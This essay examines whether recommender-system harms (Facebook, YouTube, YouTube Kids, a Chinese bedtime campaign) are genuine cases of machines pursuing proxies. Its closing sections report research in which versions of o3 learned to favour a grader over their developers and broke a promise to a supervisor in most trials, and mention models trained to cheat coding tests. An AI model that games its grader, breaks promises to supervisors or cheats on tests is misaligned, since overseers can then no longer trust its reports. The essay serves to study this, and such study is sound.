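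YouTube's use of the method is more relevant, because it affects which videos people see. In 2019 Minmin Chen, a researcher at Google Brain, said at a conference that a new YouTube system called Reinforce could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. The New Statesman reported that YouTube had designed it to expand users' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site, and found the remark sinister. "State" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning for the user's situation as the model represents it, so Chen may have meant only that people would explore new topics. If YouTube set out to change people's tastes, its staff chose that aim, and the system would be a poor example of a machine finding the strategy by itself.

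Staff also select among these models. The same survey describes a recommender that engineers improved through a series of live A/B tests, in which each new version became the baseline for the next. This selection could favor a version that changes users even if the engineers never looked for that effect.

However, the periods over which recommenders maximize reward may be too short for political conversion. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a system that learns to maximize the total reward over a session, whereas Caleb Cain's path through far-right YouTube took years. The system also learns from records of what earlier recommenders showed, because it can't experiment on users during training. A manipulative sequence that no earlier recommender had shown would be hard for it to discover.

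### A bedtime campaign that increased late-night use

A field experiment in China shows that a live recommender can change people's behavior for weeks in a way its owner says it didn't want. In spring 2022, a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers to go to sleep. It raised the videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, stopping for each user who received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

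The campaign backfired. During the week it ran, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed up by almost 1% for about six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, even though the platform had long since stopped raising the videos' scores.

Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity entertainment. It therefore rarely showed them such videos and got little data that could correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that data. Afterward, the recommender showed treated users a larger share of videos about games, anime and sports, which tend to appear in the same feeds as celebrity videos, and a smaller share about books and cars. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed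 the same.

This explanation is plausible but has weak points. Luo and colleagues inferred from the feeds what the recommender had learned, without examining the model. During the campaign, the share of games rose by almost 4% and that of celebrity videos by only about 1.5%, which is odd if the recommender had mainly learned about celebrities. The researchers expected the biggest change among users who had received a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Users also became more likely to watch what they were offered in almost every category, so the videos may also have affected people directly, which the researchers acknowledge they can't fully exclude.

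If they are right, the recommender discovered preferences that users already had, so the experiment isn't evidence that preferences shifted. It is still evidence that the software contributed, because the platform presented the campaign as a way to reduce late-night viewing and what the recommender learned worked against that goal. But staff had set the score's weights to serve business goals, and they could have kept responses to the campaign out of the training data.

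Engagement rises whether a recommender discovers a preference or creates one, so the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, conclude that once people use an adaptive system, it is impossible to know whether it serves them well or has changed them to suit it. "Impossible" seems too strong, since researchers can randomly assign people to different recommenders and then compare what they want, but engagement data alone can't show which has happened.

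### Freitas-Groff's challenge

Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users in the way Russell describes, but doubted that this was already happening. He argued that people are hard to change, so any gain from making them more predictable would be indistinguishable from noise and tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already like.

Suppose the extreme item in the two-item example converts one viewer in a thousand instead of four in ten. Showing it still loses 0.2 clicks, but now gains only 0.0004 in each later round, so the gains exceed the loss only after more than 500 rounds. The Chinese platform serves a typical user about 400 videos a day, so a user could pass 500 rounds within two days. Noise is a bigger problem, because a simple experiment would need about 25 million independent observations of each kind to detect such a small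 difference reliably. Large platforms have that much data, but a recommender would have to find the effect among millions of items without knowing which one to test. Freitas-Groff's doubt is therefore reasonable if conversions are rare, but less convincing if some content changes people easily.

The replies to his post offered arguments but no direct measurements:

- Flodorner pointed to Facebook's notification system and became more worried about preference shifts after reading about it, while noting that the paper didn't show whether a method with a short horizon would have worked just as well.
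- Ozzie Gooen argued that news channels seem to change their viewers, so recommenders that lead people to such channels should too. Freitas-Groff replied that this takes prolonged exposure, and that all the clicks along the way should affect training far more than any change in the viewer.
- A commenter called nora thought that preferences probably are malleable and that recommenders probably are strong enough to detect it, in which case there would be strong pressure toward the behavior Russell describes.
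- A commenter called reallyeli preferred a simpler explanation, which is that people click on extreme political content, so a recommender that maximizes clicks supplies it and they become more extreme.

When reallyeli asked whether recommenders radicalize people "intentionally", Sam Clarke objected that intention doesn't matter if changing users is a good way to do well in training. reallyeli then suggested asking whether training would select a different model if extreme content didn't make people more predictable, and guessed that it wouldn't. This question is close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, and it's better than asking about intention because experiments could in principle answer it.

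The simpler explanation fits the Facebook documents well, because divisive posts earned their points immediately. Facebook's recommender could promote them without giving up any clicks to make users angrier later.

### Whether this caused the political harm

The claim about harm is the weakest part of Russell's argument. He seems to have in mind events such as the rise of nationalist movements in the mid-2010s, but the public accounts of reinforcement learning at Facebook and YouTube date from 2018 and 2019. Carroll and colleagues write that recommenders have traditionally had short horizons and that optimizing for long-term engagement is a growing trend. Companies may have used such methods earlier without announcing it, and A/B tests could have supplied a longer horizon. Still, the timing makes it unlikely that long-horizon training was a major cause of those events.

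Russell's later work is more cautious than the book. In a 2022 paper, he, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent to which recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

The seven-week experiment on X is the best evidence since then that a live recommender changes what people think. Freitas-Groff had proposed a similar study, in which one group would use a recommender, another wouldn't, and researchers would then compare how predictable the two groups were in the same environment. But the X experiment measured opinions, not predictability, and it doesn't show that X's recommender chose conservative posts because they would change people. The YouTube bot study found no drift, which is evidence against a strategy of gradual radicalization there, at least in 2023.

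A platform could test the behavior claim more directly. It could train two recommenders on the same data, one to optimize for the next click and the other for engagement over several months, and look for items that only the second one shows even though users are unlikely to click on them. It could then show those items to a random group of users and check whether these users later clicked more on similar material, and whether they still wanted it after several weeks on a chronological feed.

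## How much recommender cases prove about machines pursuing proxies

Russell used recommenders to support a general warning that a machine with the wrong objective will pursue it in ways nobody wanted, and Harari used Myanmar similarly. The cases support this warning less if many of the harms came from choices by companies and users rather than from the machine.

### What counts as a genuine case

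A harm is a case of machine proxy pursuit only if it meets three conditions:

- The trained system found the harmful route to a higher score.
- No person specified that route in a weight, a rule or an instruction.
- Nobody outside the company supplied it, for example by designing posts to exploit the ranking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-known examples from other parts of machine learning in which systems learned proxies that nobody had asked for or planted. Software for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for signs of disease. A game-playing program learned to run to the right through a level instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward.

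It's harder to rule out the influence of outsiders with recommenders, because they always learn from what people post and click. The test is whether someone deliberately gave the recommender a way to score well on its proxy. Users who happen to argue under political posts haven't done this, but a business that sells fake comments to promote a candidate has.

Most of the recommender cases fail at least one condition. Facebook staff set the points for angry reactions, Musk reportedly had engineers boost his posts, and Myanmar's military officers wrote their own propaganda. The Netflix thumbnails may meet all three conditions, if the model did infer something like race from viewing histories, but the harm there was small. Facebook's reshare prediction comes close to meeting them, because the model learned by itself which posts would spread, although staff had decided that such posts should rank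 higher. The rightward shift on X can't be classified yet, since nobody has separated the model's effect from that of the rest of the feed.

### How misattribution inflates the tally

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Take the claim that trained systems commonly find harmful ways to raise a proxy without anyone choosing them. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that it's true, or 20%. Suppose also that a genuine case is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it's false. By Bayes' rule, each genuine case then triples the odds:

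| Genuine cases | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 98% |

A harm that people chose would have happened whether or not machines pursue proxies, so it doesn't change the probability that they do. Someone who counts five cases as evidence would put that probability at 98%. If only one of the five is evidence and the rest are neutral, the probability should be 43%.

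The 98% also assumes that the cases are independent. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X all sell advertising and all rank posts largely by predicted engagement. Once one such feed has promoted insults because insults draw comments, it would not be very surprising for another to do the same, even if other kinds of AI never behaved that way. If the first genuine case triples the odds but each of the next four multiplies them by only 1.2, five genuine cases give 61%.

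A list of harms also leaves out cases where researchers looked for a machine strategy and didn't find one, as in the bot study of YouTube. If two such results each halve the odds, then combining them with one genuine case gives odds of 3 to 16, a probability of about 16%, which is a little below the starting point.

Nobody knows the real multipliers. A well-controlled experiment could reasonably get a factor much larger than three, and one such experiment might then outweigh all five anecdotes.

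### The YouTube Kids entry

A tally of recommender cases would probably start with a list such as the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Its first entry, *Google's YouTube Kids App Presents Inappropriate Content*, gathers 14 reports published from 2015 to 2018 about YouTube's app for children. The description reads, "YouTube's content filtering and recommendation algorithms exposed children to disturbing and inappropriate videos." Another line names YouTube, but as the developer of "an AI system, which harmed Minors".

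The reports in the entry describe many things that people did. Uploaders made videos that looked like popular cartoons, including an imitation of *Paw Patrol* titled "Babies Pretend to Die Suicide". YouTube responded that it had seen a growing amount of content that "attempts to pass as family-friendly, but is clearly not". People who want children's views make such attempts, not software. Wired reported that videos with child-oriented search terms were getting past YouTube's controls.

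The entry also includes a Business Insider report headlined "YouTube suggested conspiracy videos to children using its Kids app". Fortune (2018), apparently describing the same episode, wrote that a search for "UFO" led to videos by David Icke, who claims that lizard people secretly rule the Earth. Returning a video about UFOs for that search is not a strategy for holding children's attention. YouTube said the videos had averaged just over 100 views each on the app.

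YouTube's managers chose how to screen the videos. Software checked each one before it appeared in the app, and human moderators reviewed those that volunteers or other software had flagged. The company told Fortune that it used "human trained systems" and that "sometimes we miss the mark". On a help page for parents, *Report inappropriate videos on YouTube Kids*, Google promises a review at any hour, but only after someone has reported a video, by which time a child may have watched it. Managers could have had people approve every video in advance, but the catalog would have been much smaller.

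A filter that lets through a violent cartoon has made a mistake, which is different from pursuing a proxy. The recommender is a better candidate for that, because many of the views came from the "up next" and "recommended" lists. But a simple rule that played another video with the same characters would have produced many of those views, and the uploaders had chosen those characters deliberately.

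The database's labels classify the YouTube Kids case inconsistently. One label, assigned by software, gives "AI" as the main cause of the risk. Another set of labels has a field for the type of failure. The option closest to machine proxy pursuit is that the system's behavior didn't match its designers' true intentions, but the field is marked "Unknown/unclear". Whether a tally includes YouTube Kids therefore depends on which label is counted.

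The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, hosts a similar monitor, with summaries written by software and a notice that the contents aren't its official views. The OECD's *YouTube's AI Ad System Exposes Children to Inappropriate Content and Privacy Violations* (2023) covers a research firm's complaint about adult advertisements and tracking cookies on children's videos. Google denied breaking its policies and criticized the research. Cookies don't need a trained model, yet the title attributes the privacy violations to the "AI Ad System" too.

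A later entry, the OECD's *AI-Generated Videos on YouTube Kids Raise Alarms Over Child Development Harm* (2025), does mention that creators earn significant revenue from the videos. The case counts as an AI incident because the creators made the videos with AI. That rule is sensible for a list of harms involving AI, but the list can't show how often the AI chose the harmful approach.

Retelling adds to the problem, because someone who reads about Myanmar in Harari's book, then in a review of it and then in a headline may think these are several cases. The AI Incident Database helps prevent this by filing all 14 YouTube Kids reports under one incident number.

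### The firm and its model as one optimizer

A defender of the recommender examples could accept all of this but object to separating the firm from its model. At Facebook, staff assigned the points, a model predicted the comments, and A/B tests selected changes that raised the totals. Together they pursued a proxy at the expense of what the company said it wanted. On this view, the cases still show that a strong optimizer with a bad measure does damage, whoever or whatever does the optimizing.

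Recommender cases do show that organizations pursue proxies, but few people doubted it. Schools do the same when they teach to the test. Someone who is already 90% sure that organizations do this, and then sees five genuine cases that each triple the odds, becomes over 99.9% sure of something they already believed. The disputed claim is that a trained system will pursue its proxy even when the people in charge don't want it to, and cases in which those people preferred the proxy don't help settle that.

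If managers' incentives cause the harm, a fine or a new chief executive should reduce it even if the model stays the same. If the model finds harmful ways to reach its target by itself, the harm should also appear at a charity whose staff are watching for it. Facebook's eventual cut to the angry reaction's weight in ranking and YouTube's 2019 changes seem to fit the first explanation better, because both companies reported improvements once staff had decided to act.

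AI safety researchers can take a warning from recommenders that a developer in a competitive market may keep using a system after its own employees have explained what is wrong with it.

### Effects that staff didn't foresee

Another reply is that staff can choose a metric without any idea what a model will do with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how this can happen in a very simple setting. Reinforcement learning trained a program to choose among actions, and the reward depended on each action's hidden quality. If some actions also had a trait that the reward ignored, training made that trait more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany poor quality.

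The paper predicts such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is:

**change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success**

Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. Suppose half the posts available to a feed contain an insult. The feed ranks posts by expected comments, so it shows the insulting posts 1.2 times as often as the average post and the others 0.8 times as often. The covariance between containing an insult and how often a post is shown is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. The average display rate is 1, so insulting posts go from 50% of the available posts to 60% of what people see. This happens even though nobody wanted insults and the scoring formula has no term for them.

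Specialists can't yet predict such side effects well. They lack a principled account of how a program's training history shapes the unintended goals it picks up, which is why Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on over 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It would be unfair to expect a Facebook manager with a one-month deadline in 2017 to have had such an account.

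So the period before staff saw the results is some evidence about machines pursuing proxies. But Facebook kept awarding points for the angry reaction for more than a year after its own researchers had connected it to misinformation, so by then staff knew about the problem and had let it continue. The Price equation also applies to any process that copies what succeeds, including a publisher that writes more of whatever got comments last week. In the invented tally, a factor of 1.5 might suit Facebook's case better than 3.

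### If agents take over the staff's choices

People at the platforms chose the measures, set the weights and decided which test results to accept. A company could instead give those jobs to an AI agent and instruct it to raise engagement. The feed might look the same, but the agent would be making the choices that people make now, and an episode like Facebook's could then be a real case of a machine pursuing a proxy.

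This is a good reason to study recommenders as a preview of what might tempt such an agent, but a weaker reason to treat them as evidence of what it would do. When Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight in ranking to zero, users were just as active as before, so an agent that looked only at activity would have had no reason to make or resist the change. Staff made it because they also cared about misinformation, which the measure left out. Whether an agent would care about anything outside its measure depends on what its training has taught it to pursue, and researchers have begun to test that in language models.

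### Reward-seeking in versions of o3

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, call reward-seeking. Behavior alone can't distinguish the two whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

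Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models had learned about the grader:

1. They used a language model to write thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles. In one collection, the grader preferred a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. Another collection reversed the preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each collection. The documents covered only what the grader and the leadership liked, so the copies had no examples of AI behavior to imitate.
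3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style.

The measure is a difference between two rates:

**gap = rate when the grader likes the style and leadership doesn't − rate when leadership likes it and the grader doesn't**

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the other party's. The researchers had to give the two parties conflicting preferences because, in early trials that included only one party's preferences, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

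Researchers applied the method to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using a version without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew as training went on. The gaps in comparisons between users and leadership, and in comparisons with a fictional EU law, changed comparatively little. If later versions had only been better at absorbing documents, all the gaps should have grown.

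The tests also covered honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

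The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, and 9% of the time after it saw documents stating that the grader favored keeping it. This drop is the more informative result because it shows the model could keep its promise. A similar pattern appeared when the model had to report figures it had a reason to falsify.

This result fits the conditions for machine proxy pursuit better than any of the recommender cases. OpenAI's staff built the grader and chose to train on it, but they didn't ask for a model that would favor the grader over them. An early version of the model responded much less to the same documents about the grader, so the training in between must have made the difference, even though researchers planted that information. The result shows only a tendency, because the broken promises did no damage outside the test.

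Attribution is easier here because the researchers could change one thing and hold the rest constant. They had saved copies of the same model from different weeks of training, and no publisher, advertiser or owner was adjusting to the model in the meantime. Facebook's 2018 update changed the ranking, what publishers wrote and how people used the site at around the same time, and nobody can rerun that year with a different model.

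Højmark and colleagues could also check their method against known answers. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method usually identified the right group, although it worked less well on the model trained to please users. They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of these models and from 2 to 15 in the other.

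The o3 result still comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main task sets. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blog post by vigji, describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean that the documents hadn't worked well, so the attempt doesn't refute their finding, but it is a reason not to generalize from o3.

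### Why training might favor it

A mathematical account of these differences would help. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely more on reward-seeking as training continues, because this general strategy scores well on many kinds of task.

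The variety of training tasks could affect which strategies a model learns. Suppose a model makes 1,000 practice attempts at one kind of task. All 1,000 can reinforce a trick that works only on that task, and they can also reinforce the habit of working out what the grader wants. If the attempts are spread evenly over 50 kinds of task, only 20 can reinforce each narrow trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce the habit. They can also reinforce the habit of reading the user's request carefully, so variety alone doesn't favor the bad strategy over the good one. Which one training favors depends on which scores higher and which the model is more likely to try.

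Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that training will produce models with such motives, partly because developers have ways to make the intended behavior score just as well. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to disobey. Developers can test the effects of task variety and inoculation prompting by training copies of one model on more or fewer kinds of task, with and without such prompts, and measuring the gap in each copy.
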